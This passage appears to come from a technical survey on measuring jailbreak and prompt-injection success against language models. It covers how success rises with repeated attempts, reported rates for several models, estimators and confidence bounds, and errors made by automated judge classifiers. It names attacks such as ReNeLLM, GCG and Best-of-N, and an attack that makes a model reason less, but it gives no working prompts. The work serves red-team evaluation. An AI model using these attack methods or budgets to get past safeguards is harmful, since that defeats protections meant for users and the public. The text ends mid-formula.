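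On logarithmic axes, the line for every size of model had a slope below 1. With a slope of 0.5, a defender who used 100 times as much compute would force the attacker to use only ten times as much. Larger models shifted the lines in the defender's favour, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually gain the advantage if that trend continued. The slopes don't show which side uses more compute in total, because the defender trains the model once, while this attacker has to use compute again for every new text. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, where a successful attack produces a wrong label rather than harmful help.

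*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses the same training runs to estimate how much defence it takes to bring attack success below 10%. It estimates that a model ten times larger needs about 62% fewer training examples, although each round of training takes more computation. When the defender trained against a weaker attack that adds random tokens, no model of any size reached the target. Equal amounts of defence computation can therefore give different levels of protection, depending on the attack used in training, just as equal numbers of attempts can differ in strength.

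Defenders can also use more computation while the model is answering. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) had two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer before responding. Depending on the attack, they measured the attacker's effort as prompt length, number of queries, optimization steps or the number of instructions planted in a web page. Many of the tasks had a clear right answer, such as an arithmetic problem with an inserted instruction to answer 42. On these tasks, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

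Harmful requests were an important exception, because the attacker often found a wording that the model could answer without clearly breaking its policy. Longer reasoning didn't prevent this. Zaremba and colleagues also built an attack to make the model think less, so the defender doesn't fully control how much computation the model uses.

The later *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) finds that extra computation at answering time helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and recommends training on attacked data first. In tests by He and colleagues, ReNeLLM still succeeded on 97% of HarmBench requests within 100 calls against gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting. They tested only that setting, so the result doesn't show how much the reasoning helped.

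### Budgets in system cards and government tests

Some developers now publish success rates at several budgets in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The clearest examples concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or web page. Unlike in a jailbreak, the user may be innocent and the planted task may not be one the model was trained to refuse, but repeated attempts have the same effect.

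The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The reported 63% is much lower, which suggests that the chance of success varies widely between cases and that some cases are very hard to break.

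In results VentureBeat reports for Claude Opus 4.6, the setting affected injection success more than the number of attempts did. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th attempt. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

In August 2026, TechFeed reported much lower figures for Claude Opus 5, 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, had 0.5% and 5.5% on the same test. The 2.0% can't be compared directly with the 63% for Opus 4.5, because the tests and the number of attempts were different. Anthropic and its partners built a new benchmark with 28 scenarios because Claude models had nearly saturated the old one, leaving little room to measure improvement.

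A single refusal rate doesn't show how much repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of jailbreaks for hacking. If every response that isn't a refusal counts as a success, ten independent attempts at each request could succeed at least once on anything from 8.5% of requests, if the same ones succeed every time, to 59%, if every request is equally likely to succeed on each attempt.

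The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has also measured how much work it takes to discover a jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests it has run since November 2023. AISI found universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. But for biological misuse, finding a jailbreak took experts 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

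Expert hours include the creative work that a count of calls leaves out. They also depend on who is searching and on that person's prior knowledge and luck, so the ratio of hours between two searches is a rough measure. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, other people can use it in seconds, and the hours spent finding it no longer reflect the effort an attack takes.

The testers' access can also affect how long a jailbreak takes to find. In one collaboration, OpenAI gave AISI's team unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some defences so that the team could test others separately. An outsider who sees only refusals might need far longer. In a more recent test of GPT-5.5, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied,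 according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. This shows a serious gap in the safeguards, but comparing the result with the biological one would require knowing the hours spent and the access allowed.

### Curves that cross

One attack can succeed more often than another when the attacker makes few attempts, but less often when the attacker makes many. Suppose each attempt with attack X has a 0.6 chance of success on half the requests and no chance on the rest, while each attempt with attack Y has a 0.1 chance on every request. With one attempt, X succeeds on 30% of requests and Y on 10%. X can never get past 50%, but Y does so on the seventh attempt.

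In Feng and colleagues' comparison on GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text overtook machine-written suffixes in this way. After 200 attempts, the random changes had a success rate of 83% and the suffixes 67%. A second judge gave lower rates, 76% and 63%, but the same order. On Llama 3.1 8B, the suffixes were still ahead after 1,000 attempts, at 100% compared with 98%. This may be because the model that wrote the suffixes was trained on Llama 3 8B, a close relative of that target.

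The curves for two models can cross too, as those for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B did in Angell and colleagues' tests.

A claim that one attack is stronger, or one model safer, should therefore state the budget at which it holds. If the real attacker's budget is uncertain, the tester can give a range and say where in it the ranking changes. A ranking without a budget is justified only if one curve lies above the other at every relevant budget, which statisticians call dominance. ReNeLLM dominates the other attacks in the table above, but only when the budget is measured in calls to the target. Against the three newer models, TAP was one point ahead of ReNeLLM at 15 calls, a difference too small to mean much.

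### Reducing a curve to one number

People often want to compare models by a single figure. The table below shows three imaginary models facing the same attack. Model C always complies with 45% of requests and never with the rest. Model D has p = 0.01 on every request. Model E has p = 0.05 on 55% of requests and p = 0 on the others.

| Summary | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR@1 | 45% | 1% | 3% |
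| ASR@100 | 45% | 63% | 55% |
| ASR@1,000 | 45% | 100% | 55% |
| Attempts needed to reach 50% | Never reached | 69 | 47 |
| Median attempts to first success, leaving out requests that never succeed | 1 | 69 | 14 |
| Area under the curve from 1 to 100 attempts, log axis | 45% | 17% | 26% |
| Area under the curve from 1 to 10,000 attempts, log axis | 45% | 56% | 40% |

The success rate at a fixed budget is the easiest summary to understand, but it doesn't show the rest of the curve. Model D looks the safest of the three with one attempt and the least safe with 100.

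The budget needed to reach 50% success reflects only one point on the success curve. By this measure model C looks unbreakable, although nearly half of requests succeed against it on the first attempt. Model E looks weaker than model D because attacks on it reach 50% sooner, but they never succeed on more than 55% of requests, while attacks on D eventually succeed on all of them. Ehghaghi and colleagues record the budget as infinite when an attack never reaches 50%. GCG therefore gets the same infinite score on the original Qwen3 4B, where it succeeded on 36% of requests, as it would on a model where it never succeeded.

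The median number of attempts to first success equals the budget needed to reach 50%, provided that the tester counts requests that never succeed as taking infinitely many attempts. If the tester leaves those requests out, a very resistant model can look easy to jailbreak. A model that complied with two requests in 1,000, both on the first attempt, would have a median of one. Instead of a median, He and colleagues report an average, counting each unsuccessful request as using the full budget. With a limit of 100 calls, a request that would succeed on call 101 counts the same as one that never would.

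The area under the curve uses every budget in the chosen range. An area of 100% in the table would mean that every request succeeded on the first attempt. A logarithmic axis gives the step from one attempt to ten the same weight as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. On an ordinary axis running to 10,000, budgets above 1,000 would take up 90% of the width and largely determine the result. Even on the logarithmic axis, the ranking depends on the largest budget included. Model D has the smallest area up to 100 attempts and the largest up to 10,000, so a published area should be reported with its range.

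## Collecting repeated attempts and computing the success curve

To plot attack success rate (ASR) against the number of attempts, a tester chooses K harmful requests, makes n attempts on each and records every result. These K × n attempts are enough to compute the whole curve from ASR@1 to ASR@n. The tester should fix n beforehand and make all n attempts on every request, even after one succeeds.

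Stopping at the first success saves calls but distorts the data. Suppose a request has a probability p = 0.01 of succeeding on each attempt, and the tester estimates p as one divided by the number of attempts up to the first success. A success on the third attempt gives an estimate of 33%, and lucky runs like this raise the average estimate to about 4.7%.

Hughes and colleagues tried each of 159 requests until an attempt succeeded or they had made 10,000 attempts. They then simulated other runs by drawing from the stored attempts in random order. If a record ends with its only success, reordering can move that success earlier but never later, so the simulated success rates after few attempts tend to be too high. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed these records alongside a set of maths problems that were each attempted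 the full 10,000 times. Two methods of estimating the curve's slope disagreed more on the jailbreak data, and they suspect that stopping at the first success is the cause.

Stopping an attack once the judge flags a success also makes the judge's mistakes harder to correct. Hughes and colleagues read every response that their judge had flagged and reclassified some as failures. By then the attack had stopped on those requests, so the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 levelled off, wrongly suggesting a limit to the success rate.

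For each attempt, the tester should store the original request, the exact attacked prompt, the full response, the verdict and the attempt's place in the sequence. The log also needs the model version, system prompt, sampling settings, random seed and any calls to a helper model. Storing full responses lets a tester apply a different judge later, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did with 310,000 responses in *Depth, Not Breadth*. They warn that the evaluation software they used scores a response as safe whenever the call to the judge fails, so an outage can make a model look resistant. They therefore check that every expected response has a verdict before reporting a result.

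### From stored attempts to a curve

Suppose a request had k successes in n attempts. To estimate how often N attempts would include at least one success, imagine drawing N of the stored attempts at random, without replacement. There are C(n, N) possible draws, where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from n. Of these, C(n − k, N) contain only failures. The share of draws with at least one success is

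1 − C(n − k, N) / C(n, N).

This is the request's contribution to ASR@N, and the average contribution over all K requests is the estimate. If fewer than N attempts failed, every draw includes a success, so the contribution is 1. Schaeffer and colleagues credit the formula to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models that write code.

If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with the same probability p, any set of N attempts has probability 1 − (1 − p)^N of including at least one success. The formula averages over all such sets, so its expected value equals this probability, which makes it an unbiased estimator.

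Suppose 2 of 100 recorded attempts succeeded (n = 100, k = 2) and we draw N = 10 of them at random without replacement. The draw excludes the first success with probability 90/100 and, if it does, excludes the second with probability 89/99. The estimated probability of at least one success in 10 attempts is 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 19.1%.

Estimating p as k/n and substituting it into 1 − (1 − p)^N underestimates the success rate on average. The error is small here, where the estimate is 18.3%, but it grows as N approaches n. Suppose many requests have p = 0.01 and each gets 100 attempts. The true ASR@100 is 63%. About 37% of the requests will have no successes, and both methods give those requests a value of 0. The combinatorial formula gives all the others 100%, so its average is 63%. The substitution method gives only 63% to a request with one success and 87% to a request with two,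 which is too little to make up for the zeros, so its average is 47%.

The shortcut underestimates the probability of success on average because 1 − (1 − p)^N flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. The worst case is k = 0, where the shortcut gives a success probability of zero however large N is.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the combinatorial formula works only for N up to n. Estimating success at larger N requires a model of how p varies between requests, which a later section covers. Even at N = n the estimate is noisy, because each request contributes either 0 or 1, so a tester who mainly cares about ASR@100 should make more than 100 attempts per request.

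Zhang and colleagues used this formula to compare two defences for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on 100 requests with 100 attempts each. SAGE instructs the model to assess a request before answering it, and the other defence is a separate classifier that screens the request. With SAGE, about 23 of the 10,000 attempts succeeded (0.2%), and 12 requests succeeded at least once. With the classifier, about 444 attempts succeeded (4.4%), and 10 requests succeeded at least once. A gap of two requests is too small to show which defence protects more of them. SAGE's much lower single-attempt success rate gave it no visible advantage against an attacker with 100 attempts, because its few successes were spread across different requests, while the classifier's were concentrated on a handful.

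### Checking that attempts are real repetitions

Zhang and colleagues had to collect much of their data again after finding a fault in their pipeline. One attack always turned a given request into the same prompt, and the target model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. The 100 stored attempts on each request were therefore copies of one attempt, apart from small numerical differences on the server. This left the single-attempt success rates valid but invalidated ASR@100, because an attacker making 100 attempts would have got more variety.

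Nobody could have spotted this fault by reading the responses, since each one was a genuine answer from the model. Zhang and colleagues noticed it only when they counted the distinct prompts while preparing a larger run. They checked 95 sets of stored results and found the same fault in several earlier rounds. They raised the temperature to 1.0 for every attack and reran the whole comparison.

The recommended check is to count the distinct responses to each request, take the median over requests and divide it by the number of attempts per request. A value near 1 means the attempts varied. After the repair, the main results scored between 0.97 and 1.00. A low value is a reason to investigate, but it does not always mean the test is broken, because a filter that blocks every attempt with the same stock message also produces identical responses.

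Attempts can also influence one another. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) notes that a regenerated answer in a chat product may depend on the earlier answers. Starting a new conversation for each attempt avoids this. If an attack rewrites its prompt after each refusal, its attempts are not interchangeable, so the tester can't shuffle them. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends treating the whole search as one trial and repeating it from the start, with nothing carried over. The formula then applies to searches, and N is the number of searches.

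### More requests or more attempts

With a fixed number of calls, making more attempts per request means testing fewer requests. The table compares three ways of dividing 10,000 calls on an imaginary model for which half of all harmful requests have p = 0.02 and the other half have p = 0. The entries are standard errors (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) in percentage points. These values hold if the tester draws the requests at random from a much larger population.

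| Design | ASR@1 (true value 1%) | ASR@10 (true value 9%) | ASR@100 (true value 43%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 requests, 1 attempt each | 0.10 | No estimate | No estimate |
| 1,000 requests, 10 attempts each | 0.10 | 0.9 | No estimate |
| 100 requests, 100 attempts each | 0.14 | 1.2 | 5.0 |

More requests give better estimates of ASR@1 and ASR@10, because requests differ from one another and only a larger K reduces the error from having drawn an unusual set. But only the last design can estimate ASR@100. The tester should therefore choose the largest N that matters, set n at least that high, and use the remaining calls for more requests.

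Research on other kinds of test also favours breadth. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) analyses a general-knowledge test and attributes about 80% of the variance to differences between questions. Its method uses calls on new questions first and on rewordings once the questions run out, which roughly halves the error. *Position* (2025), an argument for grounding AI tests in a theory of capability, also finds that the number of questions matters most, but recommends at least three wordings of each. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the best number of items for a fixed budget. This number is higher when items differ more and lower when part of the noise can only be reduced by repetition.

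Repeated attempts can still help estimate an ordinary average. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreements between runs on the same task to measure how much chance affects the result. When the runs mostly agree, the method can justify a narrower interval. On a coding benchmark with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, it reduced the median interval width by 30.6% compared with drawing outputs uniformly at random.

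The number of attempts doesn't have to be the same for every request. Kazdan and colleagues show that, for a given N, the most efficient number is roughly proportional to

√(p(1 − p)^(2N − 1)).

This is largest at p = 1/(2N), which is 0.005 when N = 100. A request with p = 0.2 is almost certain to succeed within 100 attempts, so measuring its p more precisely barely improves the estimate of ASR@100. The tester doesn't know p in advance, so Kazdan and colleagues keep directing attempts to the requests that look hardest so far. In simulations, this worked much better than equal allocation when a single very hard request was mixed with easy ones. On their real datasets, they had difficulty isolating the benefit.

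Choosing the next attempt based on earlier results has the same drawback as stopping at the first success, because the number of attempts depends on luck. Kazdan and colleagues fit a statistical model that allows for unequal numbers of attempts. A tester who prefers the combinatorial formula can use a small pilot run to set n for each request and calculate the curve only from new attempts.

### How uncertain the curve is

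Treating 10,000 attempts on 100 requests as 10,000 independent observations makes the result look far too precise. In the earlier example, one request in ten has p = 0.2 and the rest have p = 0, so ASR@1 is 2%. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error would be 0.14 points. The actual standard error is about 0.61 points, because another sample of 100 requests might include six or fourteen vulnerable ones.

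Survey statisticians describe this loss with the design effect, which Kaur applies to safety tests. For n attempts on each request, it is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between attempts on the same request. In this example, ρ is about 0.18 and the design effect is about 19, so the 10,000 attempts give about as much information as 520 independent ones. Requests written from a common template cause the same problem. For groups of 25 such requests with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4.

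A common way to calculate an interval is the bootstrap, which builds thousands of simulated datasets from the real one and measures how much the result varies. Zhang and colleagues used a two-level version. They drew 100 requests at random from their list, allowing repeats, and then drew a new number of successes for each, using its observed success rate k/n. They repeated this 10,000 times, recalculating the curve each time, and took the range that contained the middle 95% of results. Redrawing the requests as well as the attempts is meant to show how the curve might vary with a different list, rather than only between runs on the same list.

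Zhang and colleagues tested this method on simulated data with 100 requests, 100 attempts each and p = 0.01 for every request. The 95% intervals for ASR@100 contained the true value in only 4% of the datasets. When the bootstrap redraws the attempts, it often drops the only success from a request that had one, but it can never add a success to a request that had none. This produces the same bias as the shortcut and centres the intervals near 47%, when the true value is 63%. The lower end of the interval never exceeded the true value in the simulation, so Zhang and colleagues use it only as a cautious lower bound.

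When N is close to n, it is safer to resample whole requests and keep each one's stored attempts unchanged. The stored records already differ partly by chance, so resampling requests captures that chance variation as well as the variation between requests. In the simulated case, this would give intervals of about nine points either side of an estimate that is right on average.

For a more direct check, Zhang and colleagues repeated four of their measurements with a different random seed, three of them also on different hardware. The single-attempt rate changed by at most 0.32 percentage points. ASR@100 changed by at most two points for three of the models, but for Gemma it fell from 15% to 8%. Gemma had only about 20 successes in 10,000 attempts, so the number of different requests that succeeded at least once depended largely on chance. ASR@100 is therefore least reliable for the strongest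 defences.

### Requests that never succeeded

A request with no successes in 100 attempts may still have p above 0. The tester knows only that the first success would have taken more than 100 attempts, which statisticians call a censored observation. Survival times in medical trials are censored in the same way when a patient is still alive at the end, because researchers know only that the patient survived at least as long as the trial.

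Davidov and colleagues therefore use survival analysis to study the number of attempts before the first unsafe response. They train a model to predict this number from the prompt and calibrate its predictions to give a lower bound. With a 90% setting, the first unsafe response should come no earlier than the bound for about 90% of new prompts. The guarantee holds even if attempts on the same prompt depend on one another, but the tester has to set each prompt's budget of attempts before seeing any responses.

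Even without such a model, a tester can report how many requests had no successes and how many attempts each received. Schaeffer and colleagues do something similar when they fit a distribution to p. They count the requests that fall below 1/n, the smallest success rate the test can measure, without estimating p for each one.

### What zero successes prove

When every attempt in a test fails, the result still puts an upper limit on p. Setting (1 − p)^n, the chance of n independent failures, equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound,

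1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

For 100 attempts, the bound is about 3%. Kaur calculates 0.57% for 520 attempts, the size of the widely used AdvBench list, and 0.14% for 2,100. To keep the chance of seeing no successes below 5%, a tester needs 299 attempts if p = 0.01 and 2,995 if p = 0.001.

The bound is looser when attempts cluster by request. Suppose 100 requests are each tried 100 times without success. For the average p over those requests, the bound is about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. For harmful requests in general, it could be as high as 3%, because the test sampled only 100 requests and a few outside the sample might succeed every time. The true bound lies between these figures, depending on how strongly attempts on the same request are correlated. A test with no successes can't measure that correlation, so the tester has to assume a value or report the looser bound. A bootstrap doesn't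 help either, because with zero successes it gives an interval from 0 to 0.

Kaur also asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a developer says that a new model has halved the success rate, from p to p/2. After n failures and no successes, the odds that the rate is still p are multiplied by

[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n.

With p = 0.001 and 520 attempts, this is 0.77, so the clean result is weak evidence of improvement. With p = 0.01, it is about 0.07, which is strong evidence. Reducing the odds tenfold takes about 4.6/p attempts, or 458 when p = 0.01 and 4,602 when p = 0.001. Kaur concludes that ordinary benchmarks can support claims about fairly common failures, but that no feasible number of passive attempts would be enough for very rare ones.

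A skilled attacker can provide stronger evidence with fewer trials. If a search would succeed 90% of the time against a vulnerable model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, a single failed search cuts the odds that the model is vulnerable by a factor of nine. If the two rates were 90% and 85%, the same failure would be very weak evidence. Kaur's percentages are illustrative. To get real ones, a tester has to run the search on a model already known to be vulnerable, and Kaur says that developers almost never report the result of this control.

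Kaur compared eight evaluation suites, with between 250 and 2,100 items, against these requirements. Seven were large enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5% at p = 0.01, but none was at p = 0.001. These figures depend on assumed success rates, and two of the suites don't measure jailbreaks (one tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and the other is multiple choice). Comparing two models is harder, and at p = 0.01 none of the suites had an 80% chance of detecting that one model's rate was half the other's.

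Kaur also reviewed nine public reports on models released between 2023 and 2025. Only one result gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none of the reports described how strongly the trials were correlated. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 shows why both counts must use the same unit. Anthropic found harmful behaviour on four of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, so the result looks more like an ASR@5 than an ASR@1. The report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 sampled, so readers can't calculate the single-attempt rate.

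## Scoring the responses and correcting for judge error

A success curve depends on thousands of verdicts, and few testers can have people read every response. Two rates describe a judge's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Both rates compare the judge with a standard for what counts as harmful, usually the majority view of several human readers.

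### What each kind of judge gets wrong

The simplest judge searches for refusal phrases and counts any response without one as a success. It takes almost no compute and always scores the same text the same way. But it counts nonsense and evasive answers as successes, and it can miss a response that opens with a refusal and then complies.

A trained classifier is a language model trained on labelled examples to sort harmful responses from harmless ones. Testers can also give a general-purpose language model a rubric, which is a set of written grading instructions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared one classifier and three small rubric judges with human labels on 596 responses. The error rates and totals below follow from Gao's figures.

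| Judge | TPR | FPR | Share of responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with a rubric | 65% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a rubric | 17% | 0.9% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with a rubric | 6% | 0.6% | 3% |

The same responses would therefore give a success rate anywhere from 3% to 53%. Gao didn't tune the rubric, so its wording may explain some of the misses. The classifier also had an advantage because its developers validated it on these same 596 responses.

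A judge can agree with a reference judge on most responses and still miss nearly every successful jailbreak. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models sort the same 900 responses into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. The share they labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, Llama 3.1 8B never used the compliance label. It still agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of responses because most were clear refusals. Of the 128 responses that Gemini labelled as compliance, Llama labelled 96 as evasions and 32 as refusals.

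The rubric may have caused part of this. It listed fiction and educational overviews as signs of evasion, and several attacks present harmful answers in those styles. Bin Safi recommends publishing how many responses a judge put in each class, which reveals the problem without human labels. Better judges narrow the range of compliance rates but don't eliminate it. Without the three weakest judges, the rates on the first set still ran from 12.2% to 24.8%.

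People make better judges, but they are slow and sometimes disagree. In Bin Safi's study, pairs of people agreed on 85% of 40 responses from the first set and 79% of 38 from the second. Compliance was about 27% and 28% by their labels, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% by Gemini's labels on the same responses. These are rough estimates from fewer than 100 responses per set, but they suggest that even the reference judge missed many successes.

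Responses from attacked models are especially hard to judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on four open models' responses to plain requests and four attacks. They then gave four trained judges a selection in which half the responses were harmful. On average, the judges were right only slightly more often than the 50% expected from guessing. The HarmBench classifier, which was 90% accurate on Gao's data, was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

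This overstates how badly the judges would do on a full test, because people labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals. But flagged responses determine the success rate, and only 1,437 of the 6,642 (22%) were harmful. Combining judges may not help much, because when every other judge was wrong about a response, the remaining one usually was too.

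### How judge errors bias a success rate

Let r be the true rate, the share of responses that are harmful. The judge flags a share TPR of those and a share FPR of the rest, so the expected attack success rate is

TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r).

When r is small, most responses are harmless, so even a judge with a low FPR can produce more false positives than true positives. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, a true rate of 1% is measured as about 2.9%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the measured rate is too high whenever r is below FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), which is about 17% for this judge. Above that threshold, false negatives outnumber false positives, so the measured rate is too low.

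A judge can also make two equally vulnerable models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed on both models at a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. On the first model's responses, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so the expected measured success rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. On the second model's responses, the TPR is 0.90 and the FPR is 0.30, which gives 0.60. The second model looks 14 percentage points more vulnerable only because the judge's error rates differ between the two models.

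Real judges make different errors on different models and attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which both a rule-based judge and GPT-4 often scored one form of refusal by Claude 2.1 as compliance, an error that was rare with other models. They also suggest that attacks using strings of meaningless characters may produce confused answers that judges mistake for harmful ones. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of responses could raise the share of harmful ones a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Using the same judge for every model is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair.

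### False positives accumulate with the budget

ASR@N counts a request as broken if the judge flags any of N responses, so every extra attempt is another chance for a false positive. If a model never gives a harmful answer and the judge's errors are independent, the measured ASR@N is 1 − (1 − FPR)^N, where FPR is the judge's false positive rate.

| FPR per response | ASR@1 | ASR@10 | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 |
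|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

If a judge marked one in 200 harmless responses as harmful, a perfectly safe model would appear jailbroken on 39% of requests after 100 attempts and on nearly all of them after 1,000. To keep the false ASR@1,000 down to 1%, the judge could misjudge only one harmless response in 100,000.

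Unlike false positives, missed successes matter less as the number of attempts grows, because a request that succeeds repeatedly gives the judge several chances to detect a success. Suppose a request has p = 0.05 and the judge detects half of the successes. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99%, and the chance that the judge flags at least one is still 92%. At large budgets, a tester should usually worry more about false positives than about misses.

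In practice, errors cluster, because a judge that misclassifies one answer will probably misclassify similar ones, and some requests tend to get harmless answers that sound dangerous. Suppose the average FPR of 0.5% comes entirely from one request in 20, where the judge wrongly flags 10% of responses. The measured curve for the safe model then levels off at 5% instead of reaching 39%. This error is smaller but harder to recognize, because a small group of truly vulnerable requests would produce the same plateau.

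Some attacks also use the judge's verdicts to choose their next prompt, which can steer them towards responses that the judge misclassifies. Schwinn and colleagues followed several attacks step by step and found no clear rise in human ratings of how harmful the responses were. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after they multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision for that attack, the share of flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful.

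### A blind audit of two judges

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) checked two judges on 4 million responses from a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The responses were collected to test a mathematical model of Best-of-N, using 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 400 harmful requests. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of the responses and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%.

Biroli then reviewed 500 of the responses without seeing the judges' verdicts, excluded 37 that were too unclear to label, and weighted the sample to match the full set. An estimated 14% of the responses Granite flagged were harmful (95% interval 9% to 23%), compared with 79% of those HarmBench flagged (70% to 86%). Of the responses both judges flagged, 88% were harmful.

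HarmBench was more precise but found far fewer harmful responses. Of the harmful responses that at least one judge flagged, Granite caught 85% and HarmBench 30%. The same HarmBench classifier caught 97% of harmful responses in Gao's data. Random noise in the requests may have produced garbled answers that were harder to recognize, and Biroli counted even partial or degraded help as harmful.

Both judges may have missed most of the harmful responses. They passed 3.8 million responses, and Biroli found that three of the 96 labelled ones in this group were harmful. At that rate, the passed responses would include about 119,000 harmful ones, four times as many as in all the flagged responses. The true success rate would then be about 3.7%, although an estimate based on three responses is very uncertain. Granite's 4.4% would be close to the true rate only because its false alarms and misses roughly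 cancelled out.

Granite's errors also clustered. Biroli labelled 97 responses to the 20 hardest requests that only Granite had flagged, and found just two harmful. Granite wrongly flagged about 1.4% of all responses to these requests. If these errors were independent, each request would have about a 76% chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts. The curve for the hardest requests therefore mostly reflected Granite's errors.

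### Correcting the measured rate

If the TPR and FPR are known, the bias formula can be solved for the true rate:

r = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this estimator to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the judge must do better than chance, which means that the TPR must exceed the FPR. In the example of the two equally vulnerable models, the correction gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for the first and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for the second.

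The correction works only if each model has its own error rates. If the tester used the first model's rates for both, the second model's corrected rate would be (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.73, and the false gap would grow from 14 points to 23. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a case of this in real data from biology exam questions, where applying one set of error rates to two models produced a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. The smaller the difference between TPR and FPR, the more the correction magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

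Judge error rates measured on one set of responses can be badly wrong for another, as a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium, shows. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested its set of automatic judges on 859 human-labelled responses and found a TPR of 83.6% and an FPR of 37.9%. With that FPR, even perfectly safe models would appear to fail about 38% of the time. The eight models in the benchmark had a measured failure rate of only 18.65% under attack, so the correction gives an impossible failure rate of −42%.

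The judges must have raised far fewer false alarms on the benchmark's responses than on the labelled ones, which came from just 15 requests and a different group of models. Maple and colleagues warn against treating their absolute rates as precise, but consider the judges stable enough to compare models. Such comparisons require the judges' errors to be similar for every model, and they acknowledge that the errors may differ between models.

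Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision. This ignores successes that the judge misses. Precision also depends on how common harmful responses are. For a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, precision is 98% when half the responses are harmful and 31% when only 1% are. Precision measured in one test can therefore be far too high or too low for another. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid when the true rate changes, as long as the TPR and FPR stay the same.

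### How many responses to label

The correction removes bias but widens the confidence interval. Suppose people have labelled m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless responses to measure the judge's error rates, and let s be the standard error of the observed rate. The squared standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

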